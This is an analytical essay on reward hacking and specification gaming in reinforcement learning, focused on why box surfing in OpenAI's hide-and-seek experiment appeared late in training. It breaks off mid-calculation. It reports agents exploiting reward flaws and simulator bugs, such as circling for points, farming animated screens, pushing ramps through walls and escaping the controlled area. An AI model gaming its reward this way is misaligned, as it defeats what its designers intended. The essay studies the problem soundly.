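# Exploits that appear late in training, after the agent has become skilled

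## What does it mean to say that exploits are the easier path?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program, called an agent, acts in an environment such as a game or a simulated room and receives a number, the reward, for what it does. Its early actions are close to random. A learning algorithm then adjusts the agent's policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, so that whatever led to more reward becomes more likely. One complete attempt is an episode, and training can run to many millions of episodes. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that learns to put away a mug. The robot gains reward for bringing the mug closer to the sink and loses reward for breaking it.

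Designers have an intended solution in mind, but the learning algorithm works only on the reward. When the agent can earn reward without the intended solution, it may settle on an exploit, which is unintended behaviour that earns reward through a flaw or unplanned feature of the reward or the environment. Researchers also call this reward hacking or specification gaming. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm that was meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward was the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm learned to flip the block over, which raised that face without any stacking. The height was a proxy reward, the score on which the agent trains. A true reward would be a separate measure of what the designers wanted, in this case a red block on top of a blue one.

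A common explanation for why agents so often end up with exploits is that the exploit is easier to reach than the intended solution. Many well-known cases seem to fit this explanation. Others do not, because the exploit became established only after the agent had learned a substantial part of the intended behaviour. Whether these late exploits count against the explanation depends on what "easier" means.

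### Who makes the claim

An early general statement of this idea comes from research on digital evolution, in which programs or virtual creatures improve through copying, random variation and selection. Selection is based on a fitness score, which is the equivalent of the reward. In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) collected 32 anecdotes from the field and observed that exploiting a loophole in the score is "often functionally simpler" than achieving the desired outcome. In one example, Karl Sims tried in 1994 to evolve creatures that could move across land, using average ground speed over ten simulated seconds as the fitness score. He hoped for limbs or snake-like motions, but the creatures that evolved were tall and rigid and moved by falling over, some of them with a somersault.

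Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) put the point more strongly in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, writing that deep neural networks "always learn the easiest possible solution to a problem". They write mostly about image and text classifiers, and by a shortcut they mean a decision rule that does well on ordinary test data but fails when conditions change, such as recognising cows by the grass around them. What makes a solution easy, they argue, depends on the network's architecture, its training data, the measure of error and the method of optimisation. In a toy experiment, they trained a network to tell stars from moons in pictures where each shape always appeared in the same corners. A fully connected network learned to go by location, a shortcut that a convolutional network could not have taken because it applies the same filters all over the image.

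How easy a solution is to learn depends on the learner as well as the problem. The claim that networks always learn the easier solution therefore needs a measure of ease that is independent of what the network ends up learning. If the only evidence that a solution was easy is that the network learned it, the claim can't be proven wrong and explains nothing.

The collection by Dharna and colleagues contains the plainest statement of this idea for agents. In one case from the strategy game StarCraft II, each unit of an army had its own learning agent. The agents learned to run out of the area in which the training software controlled them, and the game's built-in AI then took over and fought the battle competently. Dharna and colleagues conclude that optimisation will make use of the surrounding software wherever it offers "an easier path to higher returns" than the intended task. Here, leaving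 the area required neither the fine control of each unit nor the coordination among units that the intended task did.

### Three cases that make it plausible

The boat-racing game CoastRunners awards points for hitting targets along the route, though most people take the aim to be finishing quickly and ahead of the other boats. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, OpenAI, 2016) describes an agent trained on that score. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets. Although its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players, and higher than anyone can by completing the course in the normal way.

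Circling in the lagoon took skill. The targets took time to reappear, and the boat timed its turns to hit them just as they did, which a boat steering at random would not do. People understandably call this the easy way out, since a boat in the lagoon need not learn the rest of the course, and circling may well have taken less skill than racing. Clark and Amodei do not report when in training the circling began, so we can't tell from this case how well the boat could race by then.

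The second case required far less of the agent. A developer named Whidden, whose account Dharna and colleagues reproduce, trained an agent to play the video game Pokémon Red. To encourage exploration, his first reward function rewarded the agent whenever the current screen had no close match in a store of shrunken screen images. At first this worked, and the agent soon left the starting room. Outdoors, it got stuck in a part of the starting town where water, flowers and walking characters were animated. The animations combined at random to produce new screens, and the resulting rewards were, in Whidden's words, "much easier to farm than continuing to the next town". Watching the animations took almost no ability, though the agent first had to learn to leave the house. Whidden raised the threshold for what counted as new, and the agent went on to explore the map. *Playing Pokémon Red via Deep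 Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes later experiments on the same game in which agents again exploited specific reward signals.

The evidence from NetHack that exploits are the easier path is mixed. The player must descend through more than 50 dungeon levels, fetch an amulet and climb back out. Agents succeed so rarely that they would learn nothing from a reward for success alone, so researchers commonly train them on the in-game score, which rises as they kill monsters, collect gold and reach deeper levels. According to Dharna and colleagues, many high-scoring agents in a 2021 competition learned to "camp" on early levels and kill monsters there instead of going deeper.

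The competition's own report, *Insights From the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (2022), says that many *teams* pursued score at the expense of descent. The best entries were hand-written programs, with three times the median score of the agents that used deep reinforcement learning. *Playing NetHack with LLMs* (2024) says the winner stayed on the first level until its character reached experience level 8, then descended rapidly. Some of the camping was therefore a programmer's decision, and may have been sensible preparation. Training on the score also doesn't always keep an agent near the surface. In *The NetHack Learning Environment* (2020), which introduced the software that researchers use to train agents on the game, agents that learned from the score and played the monk character reached dungeon level 5.4 on average. Researchers still train on the score, and *Up and Down the Abstraction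 Ladder* (2026) does so while reporting a separate measure of progress. NetHack clearly shows that its score is a poor proxy, but it is weaker evidence that trial and error drifts towards the exploit because the exploit is easy.

### Four meanings of "easier"

The most natural meaning is that the exploit takes less skill than the intended solution. Falling over takes fewer abilities than walking, and watching flowers takes fewer than crossing a map full of opponents. If this is what makes exploits attractive, they should appear before the intended solution, since an agent that gains ability slowly will be able to perform the exploit first. An exploit may still have prerequisite skills, which the agent needs to carry it out, as the boat needed steering and timing. But these should be more modest than the skills the intended solution requires.

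An exploit can also be easier in the sense that an untrained agent is more likely to stumble on it than on the intended solution. Trial and error can reinforce only what the agent happens to do. If an untrained policy produces a behaviour with probability *p* in each episode and does not change, the first success takes 1/*p* episodes on average, or a thousand episodes if *p* is one in a thousand. An exploit with a higher *p* than the intended solution should therefore turn up early, and a researcher could in principle estimate how early by watching the untrained agent.

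Exploits that require little skill often have good starting odds, but not always. Lehman and colleagues describe a 1997 student competition in five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. One entry was an evolved neural network that could choose extremely distant squares because of the way it encoded its moves. Opposing programs enlarged their boards in memory to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed. The trick required no understanding of the game, but a network with a different output format might never have produced it. Exploits with good starting odds should appear early, as one did in another of their cases. Robert Feldt expected to need many generations to evolve a controller for braking aircraft on a carrier deck, but he had near-perfect scores almost at once. The controllers produced forces so large that the simulator's arithmetic overflowed and sometimes recorded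 them as zero.

An exploit can also be easier in the sense that it is close to what the agent already does. Learning algorithms of this kind change the current policy a little at a time, towards whatever variation has just earned more, rather than searching all possible behaviours for the simplest. Whether the agent learns an exploit therefore depends on how likely its current policy is to stumble on it, and how much the agent gains when that happens. That likelihood changes during training. The Pokémon agent could not collect rewards from flowers until it had learned to leave the starting room, and then they were the nearest improvement available. In this sense of "easier", an exploit should appear whenever the policy comes within reach of it, which might be after a thousand episodes or after several hundred million.

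The size of the gain may matter as much as the distance. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) examines methods that improve language-model agents through repeated revision and scoring. Because the scores are noisy, these methods can identify a better revision only if its gain is large enough to detect. Shortcuts in the evaluation produce such gains because a single behaviour raises the score on most tasks at once. Across 27 combinations of model and benchmark with a reported gain above 3 percentage points, adding one sentence recovered a median of 90 percent of the gain. Adjusting a policy in a game is a different process, but it also favours one small change with a large return over many small improvements that each solve a little more of the task.

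The last meaning of "easier" is less effort for the same reward. Geirhos and colleagues compare this to linguists' "Principle of Least Effort", by which speakers come to say "plane" instead of "airplane". A speaker who shortens the word has usually mastered the long form. By analogy, an agent that can already perform the intended solution should drop it once it finds a less effortful way to get the same score. This is a prediction about where training ends up, so the exploit need not appear early. The prediction applies only if the agent has a reason to save effort, such as a time limit or a penalty for energy use.

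CoastRunners does not fit this last meaning, the usual reward for less work, because the boat earned more than it could have by completing the course. Training can eventually favor an exploit that earns more reward than the intended solution, even if it is harder. How easy the exploit is then affects only how soon the agent finds it. The phrase "an easier path to higher returns" conflates these two advantages, ease and higher reward.

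An exploit that appears after the agent has become skilled looks like a counterexample to the first two meanings of "easier", less skill and better starting odds. If agents master the intended behaviour and then need much more training to reach the exploit, the exploit probably took more skill and was no more likely to be found by an untrained agent. The best-known case is box surfing in OpenAI's 2019 hide-and-seek experiment, in which agents learned to ride on boxes only after some 380 million games, when they could already build shelters and use ramps. Late appearance alone does not prove that an exploit was harder to learn, since it may also come late because it earned no extra reward until then.

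An exploit can appear late in training whether "easier" means closer to the agent's current policy or requiring less effort. But the first meaning is compatible with any date unless someone can say beforehand which behaviours are close to the current policy. Krakovna and colleagues expected some exploits to depend on ability. They wrote that a very good learning algorithm might find an intricate solution far from the intended one, while a poorer algorithm would miss it and stay closer to what the designers had in mind.

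## What did the hide-and-seek agents learn, and in what order?

Box surfing looks like an intricate solution that only a good learning algorithm would find. To judge whether it is, we need to know what the agents could already do when it appeared and how the game allowed it. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes the experiment in full. The experiment was designed to test whether competition alone could lead agents to use tools that nobody had rewarded them for touching, not to study exploits.

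### The game

Two teams of one to three agents each, the hiders and the seekers, play in a simulated square arena 18 metres across. The arena contains two movable ramps and three to nine movable boxes, at least three of them elongated. It also has fixed walls and rooms, whose layout changes between episodes. Each episode lasts 240 time steps. The first 96 steps (40 percent) are a preparation phase, when the seekers cannot move and the hiders can get away or rearrange the objects.

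Agents receive no reward during the preparation phase. After that, hiders receive +1 if the whole team is hidden and -1 if a seeker can see any of them, and seekers receive the opposite. An agent that strays too far outside the square receives -10. The reward does not directly depend on boxes or ramps, so using them helps a team only if it keeps hiders out of sight or brings them into view.

The agents are spheres that can move, grab objects and lock objects in place, and they can combine these actions in a single step. An agent moves by choosing a force that pushes it along the floor and a torque that turns it. Grabbing binds the agent to the closest object for as long as it keeps grabbing, provided the object is near and in front of it. Once an agent locks an object, only its own team can unlock it. There is no jump action. An agent observes the objects and other agents that are in its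 line of sight and within a 135-degree cone in front of it, and 30 range sensors measure the distance to its surroundings.

The agents trained by self-play, against copies of their own policy, so their opponents improved as they did. One set of network weights controlled every agent on both teams, although each agent acted on its own observations and memory. Anything learned about moving boxes while hiding was therefore at least stored in the same network that controlled the seekers. When the researchers gave each agent its own weights, the agents still went through all six stages but needed more episodes.

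Self-play of this kind can produce an autocurriculum, a sequence of new problems that competing agents create for each other as they improve. Once the hiders have a defence that works, the seekers' old methods stop earning reward, so the seekers in effect face a new task under the same rules.

### Six stages

Baker and colleagues distinguish six stages. The table gives the total number of episodes at which each new behaviour appeared.

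| Stage | New behaviour | Total episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | Seekers chase, hiders run away | From the start |
| Fort building | Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them | About 25 million |
| Ramp use | Seekers use ramps to get into the shelters | About 100 million |
| Ramp defence | Hiders move the ramps away and lock them | About 110 million |
| Box surfing | Seekers ride on boxes to the shelters | About 380 million |
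| Surf defence | Hiders lock the unused boxes as well | About 458 million (press reports) |

To build a shelter, hiders put boxes together or against a wall and lock them, so that seekers can't see in or move the boxes. Hiders often divide the work, each bringing its own box. After another 75 million episodes, seekers learned to get past these shelters by dragging a ramp over, climbing it and dropping inside. This is an ordinary use of the ramps, which the researchers had put into the game.

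The hiders needed only 10 million more episodes to counter it. During the preparation phase, they dragged the ramps to the edge of the play area, locked them there and built their shelter at a safe distance. Some press accounts describe the hiders taking the ramp into the shelter instead, but that happened in a simpler version of the game, in which ramps could not be locked. The difference matters for what came next, because a seeker can still climb a ramp that is locked at the edge of the play area.

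The researchers thought that ramp defence would be the last stage. *AI plays hide-and-seek, finds new strategies along the way* (Doyle, 2019) lists four outcomes they expected, ending with ramp defence. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that the six strategies included some "we did not know our environment supported". Baker told the news site Inverse that the team was "probably the most surprised to see box surfing emerge" (Benson, *Scientists have created A.I. bots that can use tools and play hide-and-seek*). So the agents had learned everything their designers had foreseen by about 110 million episodes, and the first seeker learned to ride a box only after more than twice as many additional episodes.

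### How firm are the dates?

Baker and colleagues plot three separate training runs and their mean, but for each stage they give a single number of episodes, with no range across the runs and no threshold for when a behaviour counts as learned. In a separate test of how training speed depends on scale, they report that their standard set-up reached ramp defence after 132.3 million episodes, or 34 hours, somewhat later than the 110 million in their main account. Box surfing followed roughly 250 to 270 million episodes after ramp defence, whichever figure is used. At the pace of that test, it appeared about four days into continuous training. This is consistent with Benson's figure for the whole experiment of nearly 500 million games in five days, with around 4,000 running in parallel.

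The date of the last stage comes only from the press. Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* reports that box surfing began after "almost 390 million games" and the hiders' defence against it after 458 million. Doyle puts box surfing at 388 million games and the defence 70 million later, which also gives 458 million. This agreement suggests that both sets of figures came from OpenAI, so they are probably right but don't independently confirm each other. Other press dates need more care. Engadget's *OpenAI experiment proves that even bots cheat at hide-and-seek* puts ramp use at 75 million games and ramp defence at 85 million, apparently because its writer mistook the intervals between stages for totals.

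Baker and colleagues tracked the stages partly by measuring how far boxes and ramps moved and how many of them were locked. Fort building caused a large rise in the movement and locking of boxes during preparation. When seekers learned to use ramps, ramp movement rose in the main phase of the game. Box surfing only slightly increased box movement in the main phase, so anyone who checked these numbers without watching the games could easily have missed it.

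### How box surfing works

In the example that Baker and colleagues trace, a single hider locks both ramps and shuts itself inside a shelter made from two boxes and an interior wall. The seeker cannot unlock or move the ramps, so it drags an unlocked square box next to one of them. Boxes are too high to climb from the floor, as Quanta Magazine explains, so the seeker goes up the ramp and jumps onto the box. It then grabs the box underneath it and moves, and the box slides across the floor with the seeker on top. When they reach the edge of the shelter, the seeker jumps in.

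A person could not ride a crate this way. People walk by pushing backwards against the ground, which pushes them forwards. Someone standing on a crate can push only against the crate, which pushes back equally, so holding on more tightly doesn't help. In the simulation, the movement action applies a force directly to the agent's body without the agent pushing against anything, even when it is off the ground. Because grabbing binds the agent to the box, the force moves the box too.

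This force looks normal when an agent is on the floor. An agent moving itself along the ground looks much like one walking, and a box moving with an agent beside it looks as though the agent were pushing or pulling it. The simplification made a visible difference only after an agent had got onto a box and grabbed it. According to Quanta Magazine, a seeker on a box has two advantages, since it can both travel and look over walls.

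The hiders responded by locking the boxes they did not need before building the shelter. Seekers cannot drag a locked box to a ramp, and without a box beside it, the ramp at the edge of the arena gives them nothing to climb onto. Yet the hiders' reward kept falling even after they discovered this defence. Baker and colleagues think the likely reason is that teams of one or two hiders often did not have time to lock every box before the seekers were released, which left boxes for the seekers to ride. In support of this, they found that teams of two and three hiders locked 25 and 36 percent more boxes, respectively, than a lone hider. With nine boxes and two ramps in play, a lone hider has fewer than nine time steps of preparation per object, and it must also build a shelter in that time.

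### The other unplanned behaviours

OpenAI's announcement also listed surprising behaviours, and the technology site Packt Hub reproduced the list. Besides box surfing, the list has two tricks with ramps and one with boxes.

The seekers learned to launch themselves into the air by running at a wall with a ramp, rather than setting the ramp against the wall and climbing it as usual. The launch worked only when the ramp met the wall at the correct angle, according to an OpenAI tweet quoted in Tech Monitor (2019). OpenAI didn't explain in its short description where the upward push came from. It may have come from an error in how the simulator handled the collision between ramp and wall, but that is a guess.

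Hiders also learned to use the ramps to their advantage, by removing them from the play area. Dharna and colleagues explain that a hider pushed the ramp into a corner at just the right angle, so that it went through the wall and out of the seekers' reach. A simulator keeps solid objects apart only by calculating a force between them when they touch, and a hard push at an awkward angle can evidently make that calculation fail. For hiders this is a better defence than locking a ramp, because nobody can use a ramp that is outside the arena.

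If hiders had regularly removed both ramps in the runs that produced box surfing, the seekers would have been unable to get onto a box. Ramp removal must therefore have been uncommon in those runs by the time box surfing appeared, or it happened in another version of the environment. The simpler version had a penalty for bringing an object outside, which would make removing ramps not worthwhile. In describing the main game, Baker and colleagues mention a penalty only for agents that go too far outside.

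According to Packt Hub's copy of the list, agents in rare cases ran away with a box when there was no penalty for leaving the play area. Dharna and colleagues describe a stronger version in the first builds of the environment, which had no outer boundary. Hiders there learned to grab a wall and run backwards with it forever, keeping it between themselves and the seekers, so they always won. The researchers stopped this by adding boundary walls and the penalty for leaving. We therefore know that the behaviour appeared early in the project, but not how many episodes of training it took. It clearly needed little skill, since an agent only had to grab something and keep running, without building a shelter or handling a ramp. In some later tests without rooms or interior walls, hiders again ran away behind boxes, using them as movable shields, and those agents never learned to use ramps.

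Box surfing is the only item on OpenAI's list that is dated to a point in training. Press accounts are vague about when the ramp exploits appeared. Engadget writes that the agents "eventually" learned to shove ramps through walls, and Benson writes that they did so "at one point". OpenAI's launch tweet, which The Sociable quotes, describes agents as "ultimately using tools in the environment to break our simulated physics". "Ultimately" suggests a late stage, but the tweet could well be about box surfing.

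Hiders had nothing to gain from removing ramps until seekers began to use them, at about 100 million episodes in the main experiment, so the removal trick probably appeared no earlier than that. But it might have appeared soon afterwards, at about the time hiders learned to lock ramps. Seekers, too, might have learned to launch themselves shortly after they first used a ramp in the ordinary way, or even at the same time. Both tricks required agents to handle a ramp with some precision, so they are evidence that exploits can take skill, but not that exploits appear late in training.

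Another surprise, not on OpenAI's list, appeared in a variant of the game where seekers earned reward by collecting food and hiders by preventing them. Baker and colleagues hoped that hiders would build a large shelter around the food. Instead, after about 70 billion samples of training, hiders learned to push the motionless seekers into a corner during the preparation phase and wall them in with elongated boxes. When there were two seekers, two hiders pushed them while a third followed at a distance, then quickly fetched a box to close the trap. Agents in the main game took 31.7 billion simulated frames to reach ramp defence, so if samples and frames are comparable units, this behaviour took more than twice as long. Baker and colleagues do not describe what the hiders could do before they found it, so it might have been their first effective strategy.

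### Did box surfing happen again?

Box surfing appeared in several variants of the original experiment. In one, each agent had its own network weights. Two others always had one hider and one seeker, and one of these also fixed the number and shapes of the boxes. The first four stages appeared in even more variants, including one that gave hiders extra reward for eating food.

They also recurred in the simpler version mentioned earlier, which Baker and colleagues call the quadrant environment. It has one fixed room with one or two doors, two boxes and one ramp. Hiders learn to block the doors with the boxes. Once seekers have learned to use the ramp, hiders pull it into the room before blocking the doors. The progression ended there. Box surfing could hardly have followed, because a seeker outside a properly closed room has no ramp to climb and no free box to ride.

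This limits what we can learn from several later studies. *AutoDIME* (2022) tested methods in which a "teacher" algorithm chooses the conditions for each game, such as where boxes and ramps start. In a quadrant environment, its agents went through the same four stages, and in the one run it plots, hiders learned to drag the ramp away after around 40 million episodes. *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* (2023) also used a quadrant, with two hiders, one seeker, one ramp and one box. It reports four stages ending in ramp defence. Since the hiders lock the only box in the doorway, the seeker has nothing to surf on.

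A better test comes from *SRL* (2023), which describes a system for spreading reinforcement learning over more than ten thousand processor cores. It uses the full game, with up to three agents a side, three to nine boxes, two ramps and random walls, so everything needed for box surfing was there. The stages it lists are running and chasing, locking boxes, using ramps and locking ramps, but not box surfing. The most likely explanation is that training ended too soon. In the original experiment, box surfing appeared some 270 million episodes after ramp defence, so a run that ended soon after ramp defence would produce this list. The SRL result therefore confirms the order of the first four stages in the full game, but doesn't show whether seekers would have learned to surf with more training.

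The most recent return to the game, *AgentGarten* (2026), used a pretrained model that already had general knowledge of objects and tools to control one hider and one seeker. The agents saw only rendered images, acted by writing short Python programs, and wrote down lessons after each round of five games for use in the next. Hiders built a shelter from panels by round 4, and seekers crossed walls with a ramp by round 10. *AgentGarten* rightly warns against comparing learning speeds directly, since the 2019 agents had to learn from scratch what a ramp could do. Shelters again came before ramp use, but the reported milestones stop there, before any hider had locked the ramps away and given seekers a reason to try a box instead.

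## Was box surfing an exploit, and what did it require?

Box surfing counts against the claim that exploits are the easier path only if it was an exploit, since it wouldn't be surprising for a clever but legitimate strategy to appear late. It must also have depended on skills the seekers had already learned, because even a simple trick can appear late by bad luck. It is not clear that either condition is met. Box surfing may have been a legitimate strategy, because the seekers were rewarded for seeing hiders and riding boxes let them do that.

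### What the formal definition requires

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. They start from an environment, which consists of the possible situations, the available actions and the rules by which one situation leads to the next. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation. The value of a policy π, written J(π), is the total reward it collects on average, with later rewards usually counting for less. Two reward functions are "hackable", relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

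J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Changing the policy from π to π′ raises J₁, the value under the proxy reward, but lowers J₂, the value under the true reward.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with three rooms, all equally important to the owner. If the robot earns reward only for the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores 1 under this proxy and cleaning the bedroom and kitchen scores 0, although the owner values them at 1 and 2. If it earns equal reward for the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal is possible, even though the proxy still omits the kitchen.

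With the hiders' policy fixed, the seekers in hide-and-seek face an ordinary environment. Their proxy reward depends only on whether a hider is in view. If the designers wanted seekers to find hiders, the true reward is the same function. The two rewards then cannot rank two policies in opposite orders, so box surfing was not reward hacking by this definition.

If the designers' true reward would have deducted points from a seeker that moved a box while standing on it, surfing would raise the proxy and could lower the true reward. But adding such a penalty afterwards doesn't show that surfing was an exploit, because almost any added preference would make the pair of rewards hackable, whatever the agents had done. Skalse and colleagues show that, over the set of all policies, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy in the same order or if one of them is indifferent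 between all policies. They call their definition "arguably too strict" and point out that a hackable pair does not always lead to hacking. Their proofs also assume a finite number of situations, whereas objects in hide-and-seek can be anywhere on the floor.

The definition fits poorly mainly because it compares two rewards in one environment. In hide-and-seek, the reward matched what the designers wanted from the seekers, but the designers misunderstood the environment. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proposes a counterpart for such cases, which compares two "transition models" (descriptions of what each action leads to) under one reward. Two models are exploitable if policy π ranks above π′ under one model and below it under the other.

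The definition requires that the ranking of two strategies reverse between two models. Here, one model is the simulator and the other is the physics the designers had in mind, in which nobody can propel a box by standing on it. In the simulator, a seeker that surfs does better than one that walks around the shelter looking for a gap. Under the designers' physics, the surfer would be stuck on a box at the edge of the arena and the walker would presumably see more, so the ranking reverses.

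This definition fits better, though it is usually applied to an agent that trains in an inaccurate model and then fails in the real world. The hide-and-seek agents never left the simulator, so surfing never stopped working for them. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also proves that any model exploitation can be rewritten as reward hacking, although the reverse does not hold. The proof constructs a second reward function that assigns reward to whatever the losing policy does more often than the winning one. Box surfing can therefore be described as reward hacking, but only with a "true reward" constructed to give that answer, which may not be anything the designers wanted.

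### An exploit of the environment or an invention?

Baker and colleagues treated box surfing as an exploit when they discussed their results. They wrote that agents were "very skilled at exploiting small inaccuracies in the design of the environment", and gave seekers surfing on boxes as their first example. They called these behaviours unwanted and suggested research into environments that would not produce them.

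Dharna and colleagues agree. They distinguish agents that game an objective from agents that pursue the right objective through a weakness in the environment, and they put hide-and-seek in the second group. In their view, the designers wanted creative strategies that a human player might try and that didn't rely on flaws in the physics. This fits the experiment's stated aim of showing that competition can produce "physically grounded and human-relevant behavior".

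When agents surfed, the simulator moved the box according to the forces it received, and the odd force came from the movement action that OpenAI had designed. Dharna and colleagues are therefore not quite right when they also call surfing a bug in the physics simulator. The simulator did fail when hiders pushed ramps through walls, because it handled the contact incorrectly. In his news report, Benson similarly described surfing as one of the agents' strategies and used the word "glitches" only for the removal of ramps.

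However, a badly designed action is still a flaw in the environment. Krakovna and colleagues count the choice of training environment, along with the reward, as part of the task specification. One of their examples is a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk but hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. They argue that the underlying problem in such cases is "a failure of abstraction" rather than the bug itself. By this they mean that the designer has relied on a false assumption, often without having thought about it. OpenAI's designers made a false assumption about what an agent could do on top of a box.

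One argument for calling surfing an invention rather than an exploit is that the game's rules did not forbid agents to climb on boxes. Quanta Magazine described surfing as a more innovative use of tools than the programmers had imagined, and Baker told the magazine that it was exciting when it appeared. The experiment tested whether agents would use tools without being rewarded for it, and a seeker that rides a box to a shelter is using a tool. The researchers also presented surfing as a result, counting it and the hiders' defence against it as two of their six stages. By contrast, when hiders in an early version escaped forever behind a wall, the researchers changed the game to stop it.

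How researchers respond to a behaviour can affect how others classify it. Dharna and colleagues say they could have listed the endless escape as a case of gaming the reward, because OpenAI fixed it by changing both the environment and the reward. They say they could also have listed the StarCraft II agents that left the area of control this way if the researchers had penalised them instead of changing how the boundary worked. Classifying behaviour by its repair is unsatisfactory, since the agents do the same thing whichever repair someone later chooses. It also doesn't tell us how to classify box surfing. OpenAI could have removed the force on agents that were off the ground or penalised them for riding, but it did neither in the runs it reported.

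Krakovna and colleagues are more cautious about separating exploits from legitimate solutions. They place unexpected solutions on a spectrum from the flipped Lego block to Move 37, and write that "we don't have an objective way to distinguish between them". The Go program AlphaGo played Move 37 in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. The move astonished experts and helped AlphaGo win the game.

Box surfing was an exploit because it earned reward in a way the designers did not intend, through an unplanned feature of the environment. A fairly good test is whether a behaviour would still earn reward if the environment worked as its designers believed it did, and box surfing would not. Move 37 would be just as strong on a wooden board, because it relied only on the rules of Go, and climbing a ramp into a shelter would also still earn reward.

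Box surfing was an unusual exploit because it made the experiment less realistic without making the seekers any worse at what the designers wanted them to do. Nobody could have detected it by looking for a gap between the seekers' proxy reward and how well they found hiders, because the two were the same.

### Six steps for one seeker

To surf into a shelter, a seeker must carry out six steps in order. The table lists each step with the closest skill the agents had learned at an earlier stage.

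| Step | What the seeker must do | Closest earlier skill |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch a box | Find an unlocked box, grab it and drag it away | Dragging ramps to shelters |
| Place it at a locked ramp | Leave the box close enough to jump onto from the ramp | Placing a ramp against a shelter |
| Climb | Go up the ramp and jump onto the box | Climbing a ramp to enter a shelter |
| Grip | Grab the box from on top | Grabbing objects from the floor |
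| Steer | Keep hold of the box while moving towards the shelter | Dragging objects along the floor |
| Drop in | Leave the box at the edge of the shelter and land inside | Jumping from a ramp into a shelter |

Seekers had practised most of this since they learned to use ramps, at about 100 million episodes. Only gripping and steering a box from on top was new, and it used the same controls as dragging a box along the floor. But seekers had to use these skills in a new order. With ramps, they had moved the ramp to the shelter and climbed it there. To surf, they had to climb onto a box at the edge of the arena, far from the shelter, and then ride it there. A seeker that grabs the box before climbing only drags it along the floor, and one that moves off without gripping it leaves the box behind.

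Climbing a ramp is the clearest prerequisite, because the boxes are too high to climb from the floor. Fetching and placing a box are prerequisites for surfing reliably, but perhaps not for surfing once, since objects start each episode in random places and a seeker might occasionally find a box already beside a ramp. Baker and colleagues did not test agents that lacked one of these skills, so this list is based on how the game works and on the example they trace.

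Surfing therefore required an agent to coordinate a series of actions in the right order, but it did not require teamwork. Baker and colleagues tested five variants with a single agent on each team. Agents went through all six stages in the two variants with walls, but reached only two stages in the three without walls. In the example they trace, a lone seeker also does everything itself. Their statement that "in all stages of strategy agents must learn to coordinate within their team" is therefore too strong.

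A seeker didn't need a partner to surf, because the whole team earns reward as soon as any one seeker sees a hider. Baker and colleagues' evidence of teamwork is mostly about hiders. Lone seekers learned to surf in two variants, but Baker and colleagues don't report when, so we can't tell whether lone seekers needed more or fewer episodes than seekers with partners.

### Did the agents become more capable in general?

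Besides learning to drag and climb ramps, the agents might have gained broader abilities, such as a better memory, that made surfing possible. Baker and colleagues tested this indirectly by measuring how well a copy of the policy from each of the six stages did on five new tasks. These tasks used the same kinds of objects and actions as hide-and-seek.

Three of the tasks tested memory and navigation:

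- In Lock and Return, an agent had to find a box among six randomly generated rooms, lock it and return to where it started.
- In Sequential Lock, it had to lock four boxes in an order that it could discover only by trying, and use ramps to move between three rooms without doors.
- In Object Counting, it watched six boxes move left or right until they were hidden behind a wall, and then had to predict how many had gone each way.

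The other two tasks tested manipulation. In Construction From Blueprint, an agent had to place boxes on up to four marked sites, and in Shelter Construction it had to enclose a cylinder with boxes.

For every task except Object Counting, the researchers reset the final layers of the policies' networks to random values, then trained the policies further on the new task. For Object Counting, they left the policy unchanged and trained only a small classifier to read the answer from the policy's memory.

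Performance on the memory and navigation tasks, except Object Counting, improved as hide-and-seek training went on. On Lock and Return it rose at every stage, and the stage-six policy did 20 percent better than the stage-one policy. On Object Counting, the stage-one policy did extremely well, but later policies lost this ability. Scores on the manipulation tasks were largely unrelated to stage. A stage-one policy, from when agents only ran and chased, did about as well as later policies that had learned to build shelters and ride boxes.

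The Lock and Return result is consistent with agents having gained broader abilities before surfing appeared, but it does not show that surfing depended on them. Longer training could have separately improved memory and led to surfing. The 20 percent figure also includes whatever the agents learned after surfing began. By stage six, hiders were locking every box they could, and the same network controlled both teams, so some of the improvement may come from practice at locking boxes.

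Despite their manipulation scores, the agents had gained some skill with objects, since they could arrange boxes into shelters, which they could not do at stage one. OpenAI wrote that its agents had a "latent skill to move objects in a precise manner" during the game, but could not use it elsewhere after a small amount of further training. Baker and colleagues suspect that the agents' skills were entangled with the setting where they learned them. Resetting the final layers may also have contributed, since those layers turn the network's internal representations into actions, and each policy had to relearn that step.

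The tests measured how readily skills carried over to new tasks, while surfing needed skills that worked in hide-and-seek itself. The tests also left out much of what surfing involves. The manipulation tasks contained no ramps, and no task required an agent to move a box while standing on it. Sequential Lock came closest to surfing because it involved both boxes and ramps, but Baker and colleagues give no figure for how much performance on it improved between the stage when seekers learned to climb ramps and the stage when they learned to surf.

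## Why did box surfing take 380 million games to appear?

Seekers could climb ramps after about 100 million games, but they did not ride boxes until about 380 million. They may have lacked some ability that surfing requires, or they may have had the ability but nothing to gain from using it. Or surfing may have been possible and worthwhile for most of that time, and the learning algorithm was slow to find it. All three explanations could be partly true, but each implies a different change that would have made surfing appear sooner.

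### Missing skills

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much earlier learning could matter. Suppose surfing takes four steps: bringing a box to a locked ramp, climbing onto the box, gripping it from on top, and steering it to the shelter. Suppose also that an untrained seeker does each of these by chance in 1 game in 100, independently of the others. The chance that all four coincide in one game is

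(1/100)⁴ = 1/100,000,000,

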